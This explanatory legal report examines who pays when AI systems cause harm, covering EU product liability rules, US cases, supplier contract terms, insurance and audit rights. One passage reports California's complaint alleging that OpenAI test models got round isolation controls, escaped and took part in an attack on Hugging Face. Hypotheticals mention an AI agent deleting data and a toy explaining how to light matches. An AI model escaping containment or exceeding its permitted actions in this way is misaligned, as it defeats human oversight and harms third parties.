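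Both firms could also argue, probably unconvincingly, that the product was not defective because the directive does not treat information as a product. They could compare the toy's answer, which was only words, to bad advice in an e-book, which the directive does not cover. But the family's complaint is about a toy that gives such answers to children. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly is liable for its harmful behaviour, and the foreseeable behaviour of children counts as part of a product's use. However, no court has yet applied these rules to a language model's answers.

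### Updates and modifications

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes allowing another firm to supply updates. If the developer releases a new version three months after the family buys the toy, and only that version gives instructions for lighting matches, the toymaker is still liable.

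The toymaker may be responsible even for a model that the parents chose themselves. Software is within the toymaker's control if the toymaker presents it as part of the product, but not if the toymaker only makes it technically possible to connect it. A menu of models on the toymaker's own website looks much more like presenting them as part of the product.

A firm that substantially changes a product without the original manufacturer's authorisation becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial change, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test resembles the AI Act's test for a new provider, but a firm should check both, because this one requires a new or greater danger.

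An integrator that removes a downloaded model's refusals and sells the result as a children's tutor would probably meet that test. It may also be the only firm an injured child's family can sue. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for it. A model developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services would have trouble claiming that it has no commercial purpose. The recitals' examples of commercial supply are software provided for a price or in exchange for personal data, and neither quite fits a free download.

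### Proving the defect

The family has to prove that the toy was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They have the toy but not the test results, system prompts or logs, which the companies hold.

If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the recitals, this includes documents that the defendant has to compile for the case. The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand.

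This duty applies only to defendants. If the family sues only the toymaker, the directive does not require the developer to hand over anything, though national law might. The family therefore has a reason to sue both firms even if the toymaker could pay the whole claim.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by lacking logs that the law requires;
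- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the family proves a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. A further presumption, written with cases like AI in mind, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The family then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions, so they do not make a company liable for every harm involving its product.

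### Joint liability and recourse

Suppose the family's losses are €200,000 and the court finds both the toymaker and the developer liable. The family can collect the full €200,000 from either, though not from both. If the developer pays and national law puts 70% of the responsibility on the toymaker, the developer can then try to recover €140,000 from the toymaker, which lawyers call recourse. If the toymaker has gone bankrupt, the developer bears that loss and the family still keeps the full €200,000.

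No contract can reduce what the family receives, and national law cannot cap it. A firm's liability also stays the same if someone else, such as a hacker who used a weakness in the toy, contributed to the harm. European Union rules do, however, let a small software company and the manufacturer using its component agree in advance that the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from the software company. OpenAI and Google are far too large to use that exception.

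The family has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Why the rejected applicant needs another route

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only people can claim, not companies, so a family could claim for photographs that an AI agent deleted, but the bank could not claim for its deleted records.

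A rejected applicant has usually lost a chance of a job and the wages it would have paid. Lawyers call this pure economic loss because it does not result from injury or property damage. The recitals of the European Union's directive state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. The directive would cover clinical depression that an applicant developed after a rejection, but the applicant would still need to show that the tool was unsafe and that it, rather than the ordinary disappointment of a job search, caused the illness.

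The bank is therefore the obvious defendant for a claim under discrimination law. In the EU, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012, in a case brought by the job applicant Galina Meister, the Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate has no general right to know whether the employer hired somebody else. However, a national court may count a refusal to give any information against the employer.

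The bank's own monthly table would help the applicant a great deal. The drop after the model update, from 60 to 36 shortlisted people with career breaks out of 400, is good evidence that the tool treated the group worse, but it says much less about one person:

400 − 36 = 364 rejected applicants with career breaks

24 ÷ 364 ≈ 6.6%

If the old version would have chosen the same 36 people and 24 more, a rejected applicant has about a one-in-fifteen chance of being among the 24. This affects how much she can claim. In Germany, for example, an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination can receive at most three months' salary for the discrimination itself.

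The applicant can also claim under data protection law, including for distress. That law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the bank could not avoid the rule just by having a recruiter click "reject" beside 280 names that nobody had reviewed. If the consultancy still runs the tool and broke its own data protection duties, the applicant may be able to claim against it too.

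### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims against firms further up the chain. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, but it was never adopted. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a firm's fault had caused what the AI did. Unlike product liability, the directive could have covered a job applicant's losses.

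The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. The Commission stood by the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

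Kokalari's reply is incomplete, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to damages. The strongest point against reviving the directive is that discrimination law already eases the applicant's burden of proof against the bank. What she lacks is similar help against the consultancy and the developer. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses that problem of assigning responsibility along the chain in Jahangir's (2026) *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

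### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

An American court has allowed job applicants to sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and says all of them rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

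Workday argued that it only sold software and was not the employer. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, as Mobley alleged, the employers had handed over part of their traditional hiring work to Workday. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only sorts candidates as the employer directs. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

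In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and there appears to have been no final judgment.

The agent theory would fit a consultancy that runs a ranking service for several banks better than one that builds a tool, hands it over and leaves. It would fit the model developer worst, because no employer has asked it to choose candidates. Mobley's case rests on American statutes, so the applicant in Europe could not simply bring the same claim.

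### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the supplier of a component

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued Character Technologies, which made the app, as well as the company's founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company.

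The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech that the US Constitution protects.

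Google argued that it had not made or run the Character.AI app. Judge Conway allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to continue, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app. An ordinary developer that sells access to thousands of customers is much less involved. An integration firm owned by a developer, such as the OpenAI Deployment Company, would find it harder to argue that it was not involved.

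In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, but they did not publish the terms. The settlement resolved the family's claims without a trial, so nobody proved the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning about Google.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the developer, the consultancy and the bank cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI did something nobody told it to do.

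The law does not make any of them automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove every part of the claim, and a defendant can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another firm was more at fault. If the ranking tool were used in California, the bank could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it could blame the developer that changed the model.

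OpenAI may soon have to argue some of these questions in court. On 16 November 2026, California sued it over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that AI simply went rogue. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested dangerous models without the safeguards of its public products, in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and missed signs that the models had escaped.

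Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the incident over two and a half days. OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said it was adding stricter isolation and monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services.

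California is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI. A court could impose a far larger penalty by counting each person a misleading statement reached, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties. Neither would compensate Hugging Face for the cost of responding to the attack, so it would have to bring its own claim.

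The four cases are at very different stages:

| Case | Firm sued | Stage | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Client | Final small-claims decision, February 2024 | The airline answers for what its chatbot told a customer |
| Mobley v. Workday | Vendor | Partial refusal to dismiss, July 2024; preliminary permission for a collective claim, May 2025 | Applicants may try to prove that the vendor was the employers' agent and discriminated |
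| Garcia v. Character Technologies | App maker, its founders and Google | Refusal to dismiss most claims, May 2025; agreement to settle, January 2026 | The claims were good enough to continue, but no court decided whether they were true |
| People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation | Developer | Complaint, November 2026 | Nothing yet |

### The cheapest avoider or a solvent defendant

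In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American scholar Guido Calabresi developed an influential economic argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Making another firm pay would either leave the harm unprevented or make prevention more expensive than necessary. It would also be unfair to that firm if it could do nothing about the problem. Reed and colleagues object for similar reasons to placing the whole regulatory burden on one firm in the chain.

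For the ranking tool, the cheapest avoider is not obvious. Suppose a consultancy can test one employer's tool for bias against career breaks for €3,000, while the developer would have to spend €300,000 to find and fix the bias in the model. (These figures are invented.) The answer depends on how many employers use the model for hiring:

| Employers using the model | Cost if each consultancy tests | Cost if the developer fixes it | Cheapest avoider |
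|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €60,000 | €300,000 | Consultancies |
| 100 | €300,000 | €300,000 | Equal |
| 1,000 | €3 million | €300,000 | Developer |

One applicant's claim would involve only one employer, but to apply the rule properly, the court would have to find out how many others used the model and what each firm's testing would cost. The applicant could not find this out before choosing whom to sue, so she might lose for suing the wrong firm even though everyone agreed that the tool had discriminated against her.

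A simpler rule, based on victims' interests, is to give them one defendant that they can identify and that can afford to compensate them. If a toy injures a child, causing €2 million in losses, and its maker has only €300,000, a family that wins a judgment against the toymaker alone can recover only 15% of its losses, even if the toymaker could have prevented the accident cheaply.

If the developer always has to pay because it is the richer firm, it in effect insures its most careless customers. It might then raise prices for careful toymakers too, or refuse to supply toymakers at all. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability could stop firms from using AI agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. These are real drawbacks, although refusing to supply a toymaker that has no child filter would be a good result.

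Joint liability with recourse mostly resolves the conflict. The victim collects from a solvent firm, and that firm then argues with the others about who could have prevented the harm, which they have the documents and lawyers to do. But if the firm most at fault is bankrupt, or if the firms' contracts prevent the one that paid from recovering the money, the victim is still compensated but the firm that should have changed its behaviour does not bear the cost.

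Job applicants in Europe cannot rely on joint liability under the Product Liability Directive, but the bank is easy to find and can usually pay, so holding it responsible is a good rule for them. The rule will give the developer a financial reason to fix the model only if the bank can pass part of the loss up the supply chain.

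## How contracts move the loss between firms

When the bank compensates applicants whom its tool wrongly rejected, its contract with the consultancy largely decides how much of that money it gets back. The consultancy's contract with the company that sells it the model then decides how much the consultancy recovers in turn. These terms matter most:

| Term | What it does | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
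| Warranty | Promises something about the product, so that the buyer has a claim if it turns out untrue | The consultancy promises to test each new model version for bias |
| Disclaimer | Withdraws promises that the buyer might otherwise assume | The supplier sells the model "as is" |
| Indemnity | Promises to cover specified losses or claims | The consultancy pays if applicants sue the bank |
| Exclusion | Removes certain losses or situations from a promise | The consultancy pays nothing if recruiters skipped their review |
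| Liability cap | Sets the most that one firm can have to pay the other | €2 million |
| Audit right | Lets the buyer check the supplier's work | The bank inspects the bias tests |

### Dividing a €5 million loss

Suppose the tool discriminated and the bank owes €5 million: €4 million to 400 rejected applicants, and €1 million for a review of past decisions that a regulator ordered. The consultancy had promised to test a new model version and did not, so it is liable to the bank, up to a cap of €2 million. The model supplier had promised the consultancy advance notice of the new version and gave none. Its cap is €200,000. (All these amounts are invented.)

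If both claims succeed up to the caps, the firms bear these shares:

Bank: €5 million − €2 million = €3 million

Consultancy: €2 million − €0.2 million = €1.8 million

Supplier: €0.2 million

The supplier pays 4% of the loss. Because the cap on its liability applies regardless of fault, it would pay no more even if its model had caused the whole problem.

Even €200,000 may be generous, because suppliers usually set the cap at the customer's last 12 months of fees. Suppose the bank fills 1,000 vacancies a year with 300 applicants each, every application is 2,000 tokens long, and the model costs €5 per million tokens:

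1,000 × 300 × 2,000 = 600 million tokens

600 × €5 = €3,000

A consultancy that bought nothing else from the supplier could then recover €3,000 and would have to cover the other €1,997,000 itself. A cap like this shrinks as models get cheaper, even though a biased ranking still does as much harm.

### What the suppliers' indemnities cover

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, indemnify customers who build on its models against claims that the models' output "infringes a third party's intellectual property right". Anthropic makes a similar promise that also covers its training data. AWS (2026) promises in its customer agreement of 1 June to defend customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property. None of these indemnities would cover a discrimination claim.

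Suppliers began offering this protection when customers worried about copyright lawsuits. Proskauer, a law firm, counted Anthropic, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google among the companies offering it by the end of 2023. Starting with copyright was reasonable because the developer chose the training data and its customers cannot inspect it. The developer has less control over whether a recruitment tool built on its model discriminates, though it does decide when to release a new version of the model.

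The protection comes with conditions. Google's protection covers only paid use, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and stops if the customer keeps using the output after the rights holder complains. OpenAI won't pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters or safety features. Anthropic requires the customer to report a claim promptly and let Anthropic control the defence. Late notice can release Anthropic from its promise if the delay materially damages that defence.

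Integrators combine models with other products, so a common exclusion for claims involving such combinations is awkward for them. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining Anthropic's output with technology or content from elsewhere. OpenAI's exclusion is broader on its face, because it applies wherever the customer used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. The consultancy should ask OpenAI to limit the exclusion to claims that the combination caused.

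A reseller's indemnity may also cover only the reseller's own models. The models on Google Cloud's list of indemnified AI services are all Google's, such as Gemini and Veo. AWS's terms of August 2026, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, list Amazon's Nova and Titan models. A consultancy that rents another firm's model through either cloud therefore needs to check what the model's developer promises. It should also keep preview versions out of the finished tool, because under Google Cloud's *Service Terms*, Google offers no indemnity for previews and normally caps its liability for them at $25,000.

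### What the terms provide for wrong or harmful output

Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Its customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and warn their own users that factual statements in outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". The consultancy therefore has to pass this warning to a bank that is buying the tool to reduce how much its recruiters have to check.

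In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but not that the content would be accurate. If the documentation contained no promise about career breaks, a version that marked people down for them could still match it. ConductAtlas records that the agreement's replacement keeps the 12-month cap, the indemnity for intellectual property and the exclusion of indirect losses. OpenAI's November terms make customers responsible for whatever agents do on their behalf.

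Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the supplier. If a rejected applicant sued AWS over the bank's tool, the consultancy, as the account holder, would have to cover AWS's losses from the claim. If a court ordered AWS to hand over documents in such a case, the consultancy would also have to pay for the time AWS's staff spent responding, at AWS's hourly rates. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

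| Standard terms | Supplier covers | Accuracy of output | Customer covers | Cap on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intellectual-property claims over paid use, output and training data | No warranty | Claims about its data or about prohibited use | Last 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI (agreement of May 2025, since replaced; service terms of November 2026) | Intellectual-property claims over the service and output | No warranty | Claims about its applications, its content or prohibited use | Last 12 months' payments |
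| AWS (June 2026) | Intellectual-property claims over the service | No warranty | Any outsider's claim about its use of the service | Last 12 months' payments for the service at fault |

The caps in the last column do not limit the indemnities, so a customer who can recover at most €3,000 from the supplier could owe the supplier far more.

All three companies also exclude liability for indirect losses. The supplier could argue that the €2 million the consultancy paid the bank is an indirect loss, and whether that argument would succeed depends on the law that governs the contract. If it succeeded, or if the supplier's disclaimer barred the claim, the supplier would pay nothing and the consultancy would bear the full €2 million.

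### Changing one term at a time

Each row below changes the original example in one respect. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Change | Bank | Consultancy | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The consultancy's cap rises to €4 million | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| The supplier's cap rises to €1 million | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The consultancy gives an uncapped indemnity for regulatory claims, meaning costs that a regulator imposes | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
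| The same indemnity also includes applicants' claims under discrimination law | 0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| The consultancy owes nothing if the bank broke the usage policy, and the bank did | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the supplier's contract has that exclusion | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A higher supplier cap helps the consultancy here, but it would help the bank only if the consultancy could not otherwise afford to pay. The bank's lawyers should therefore focus first on the consultancy's cap.

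The two indemnity rows differ only in how they define "regulatory claims", and that difference is worth €2 million to the bank. A buyer reading quickly could easily assume the term includes lawsuits by applicants under discrimination law.

The exclusion for breaking the usage policy is the most dangerous change for the bank. Suppose its recruiters rejected people without reading their applications, which the policy forbids. Reading them all would have caught half of the wrong rejections and saved €2.5 million. If the exclusion applies to any breach, the bank recovers nothing. A fair exclusion would remove only that €2.5 million from its claim. The other €2.5 million is still above the consultancy's €2 million cap, so the bank would recover €2 million, the same as before.

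The order in which the bank makes its claims can also matter. Suppose it bought Google's cloud services from the consultancy as a reseller, and also had its own agreement with Google. Google's terms then generally release Google from damages to the extent that the bank "has claimed" them from the reseller for the same event. Read literally, this includes damages the bank claimed but did not recover, so a bank that claims €5 million from the consultancy and collects €2 million cannot pursue Google for the other €3 million. The bank should therefore take legal advice before making its first claim.

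### The squeezed middle

A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls a firm that builds on another firm's model the "squeezed middle". Its customers want definite promises about intellectual property, privacy and data, but the model's developer may not give it equivalent promises or enough information. The same problem arises with reliability. In the original example, the consultancy promises the bank a tool that passes its bias tests, while the supplier promises the consultancy nothing about accuracy, and that mismatch costs the consultancy €1.8 million.

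Success makes the squeeze worse. If the consultancy sells the tool to five banks and one new model version causes the same loss at each, it owes €2 million five times. The supplier's cap normally applies to everything it owes the consultancy under their agreement, so the consultancy recovers €200,000 once:

5 × €2 million − €0.2 million = €9.8 million

The extra customers would raise a cap based on fees, but five times €3,000 is still only €15,000.

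An integrator supplying another firm's AI system can protect itself by accepting no more responsibility than that firm has accepted. According to SCL's template clauses, integrators will probably insist on this limit. The customer, such as a bank, then bears the loss, although it knows even less about the model than the integrator does.

But the consultancy also bears some responsibility. A liability cap can reasonably protect it from a fault that only the developer could have found, but not from one that the agreed tests would have revealed, because the consultancy can prevent that loss whatever the supplier promises.

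If the bank hired the OpenAI Deployment Company instead, it would have a much stronger case for demanding a promise of reliability, because OpenAI controls that company. The bank would still need the promise in writing from a company with enough money to keep it.

### What firms agree in practice

Figures on actual contracts are scarce. State of AI, an online collection of AI statistics, repeats March 2025 figures from the contract-rating company TermScout and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford. According to these figures, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property. Only 17% of the contracts warrant that the product complies with its documentation, so OpenAI's 2025 agreement was better than most in that respect. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and TermScout has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about their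 contracts.

Law firms report that the terms are still open to negotiation. Morgan Lewis found in September 2026 that the market had not settled on one approach. Vendors of standard AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for output, but well-advised customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards, testing and real remedies when AI does important work. Morgan Lewis suggests that higher liability caps can apply to particular risks, such as data protection or regulatory violations. Forrest and Gressel, in *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, likewise say there is no market standard. They add that when one firm fine-tunes another's model, a customer's indemnity may cover only one of the two layers, either the original model or the fine-tuning.

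These lawyers see many contracts that the public never sees, but they also earn fees from negotiating them. The market they describe is probably unlike the experience of a small integrator that accepts a developer's terms by clicking a button. The drafters of SCL's clauses also had interests of their own. They included people from Accenture, an integrator, JP Morgan Chase, a buyer of such systems, and many law firms, but nobody from a large developer of general-purpose models.

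Buyers with enough bargaining power get changes to the standard terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government customers gives them a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for. The standard agreement of May 2025 had no such clause.

### Whether insurance will pay

The bank can recover the full €2 million allowed by the consultancy's liability cap only if the consultancy can pay it. Many smaller firms would need an insurer to cover that amount.

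Older policies often don't mention AI, which leaves room to argue that they cover it. Since January 2026, however, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader, "absolute" exclusion for management and professional liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time.

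Insurers can absorb one large loss at one company, but they are understandably worried that a faulty model version could produce thousands of claims in the same month. The five banks above are a small example of this.

General liability insurance would be little use to the bank anyway, because it mainly covers injury and property damage. The policies to check are the bank's own cover for employment claims and the consultancy's professional indemnity insurance. Professional policies often exclude liability that a firm has only because it agreed to it in a contract. The uncapped indemnity that reduced the bank's share to zero might therefore be uninsured, in which case the bank could recover only what the consultancy could pay from its own funds.

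Other insurers are offering cover for AI failures. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that emerged in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. It stands to gain if that standard becomes a normal condition of cover, but an insurer that pays for failures also has a reason to make the audits strict.

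A policy tied to average performance could miss the bank's problem altogether. In the earlier example, 24 people with career breaks lost a place on the shortlist, and 24 others presumably gained one. If the bank had 10,000 applicants in all, the fault changed the result for 48 of them:

48 ÷ 10,000 = 0.48%

A policy that pays out when accuracy falls from 95% to 85% would not pay in this case. The bank should ask for one based on results for each group, and should check that the consultancy's insurance covers AI and discrimination and doesn't share one limit among all its clients. Professional policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is running, so the consultancy should agree to keep its insurance for several years after it hands over the tool.

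### Limits that the law sets

Firms cannot use these terms to reduce what an injured person may claim, and the law also limits what they can impose on each other. Anthropic and AWS both acknowledge this by applying their liability caps only as far as the law allows.

German law is strict about liability caps, for example. A firm cannot exclude liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing in advance. Courts also review standard terms between businesses, and commonly refuse to let a grossly negligent firm rely on a standard cap. If the consultancy's cap came from its own standard terms and a court struck it down, the consultancy would bear €4.8 million and the bank nothing. A cap the two firms had actually negotiated would be safer for the consultancy.

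This protection can widen the gap between what the firm in the middle owes its customer and what it can recover from its supplier. Anthropic's contracts with European customers are under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin. A German consultancy could therefore lose the cap on its liability to the bank while Anthropic kept the cap on its own liability to the consultancy.

Many European countries restrict insurance against regulators' fines, and a court may also refuse to enforce another firm's promise to pay one. The bank should therefore not assume that it will recover a fine through an indemnity.

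### Audit and notice, or a broad indemnity

Some buyers would trade a broad indemnity for the right to audit the supplier and get early notice of faults. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm develops.

Suppose the €5 million built up evenly over ten months, at €500,000 a month, and that a duty to give notice would have led the bank to stop the tool after one month. The table shows what the bank would bear, in millions of euros:

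| Contract | Consultancy can pay in full | Consultancy can pay only €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million cap, no notice | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Uncapped indemnity, no notice | 0 | 4.0 |
| €2 million cap, notice after one month | 0 | 0 |

With early notice, the total loss is €500,000, which even the weaker consultancy can pay. The €2 million cap fully protects the bank as long as the bank stops the tool within four months and the consultancy is solvent. Applicants gain most from early notice. If the wrong rejections were also spread evenly over time, early notice would reduce them from 400 to about 40, whereas an indemnity only changes who pays for the 400.

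But these rights work only if somebody uses them. A bank gets nothing from an audit clause if it never inspects the bias tests, and if it ignores a warning, it will be in a worse position in court than if it had never been warned. These rights also do little about sudden harm. If the tool leaked every application in an afternoon, notice the next morning would help the bank respond, but the bank would still need someone to share the cost.

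The standard terms give customers little right to audit a model or to be told when it changes. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave customers its latest audit reports once a year on request, but these covered security, not bias. It also promised to notify customers of any update that materially reduced what the service could do, and they then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that ranked people with career breaks lower might not count as such a reduction. Google lets customers benchmark its services themselves but not through a third party, so a bank that wants an outside auditor to compare Google's models should get permission first.

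Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology services to include help from the supplier during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. A tool for credit decisions would probably qualify, but a recruitment tool probably wouldn't. Neither this law nor the written agreement that the AI Act requires settles who pays for a loss.

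Notice and audit protect the bank against a slow, hidden harm such as biased ranking better than a broad indemnity from a firm that may not be able to pay. The indemnity is more useful for copyright claims and data leaks. Breaking a notice duty leads only to another claim under the same cap, so if the consultancy learned of the fault and kept quiet for nine months, the bank would still recover only €2 million. The contract should therefore set a separate, higher cap for failing to give notice. With a €4 million cap, the bank's share of the loss would fall to €1 million, and the consultancy would have €2 million more to lose by staying silent.
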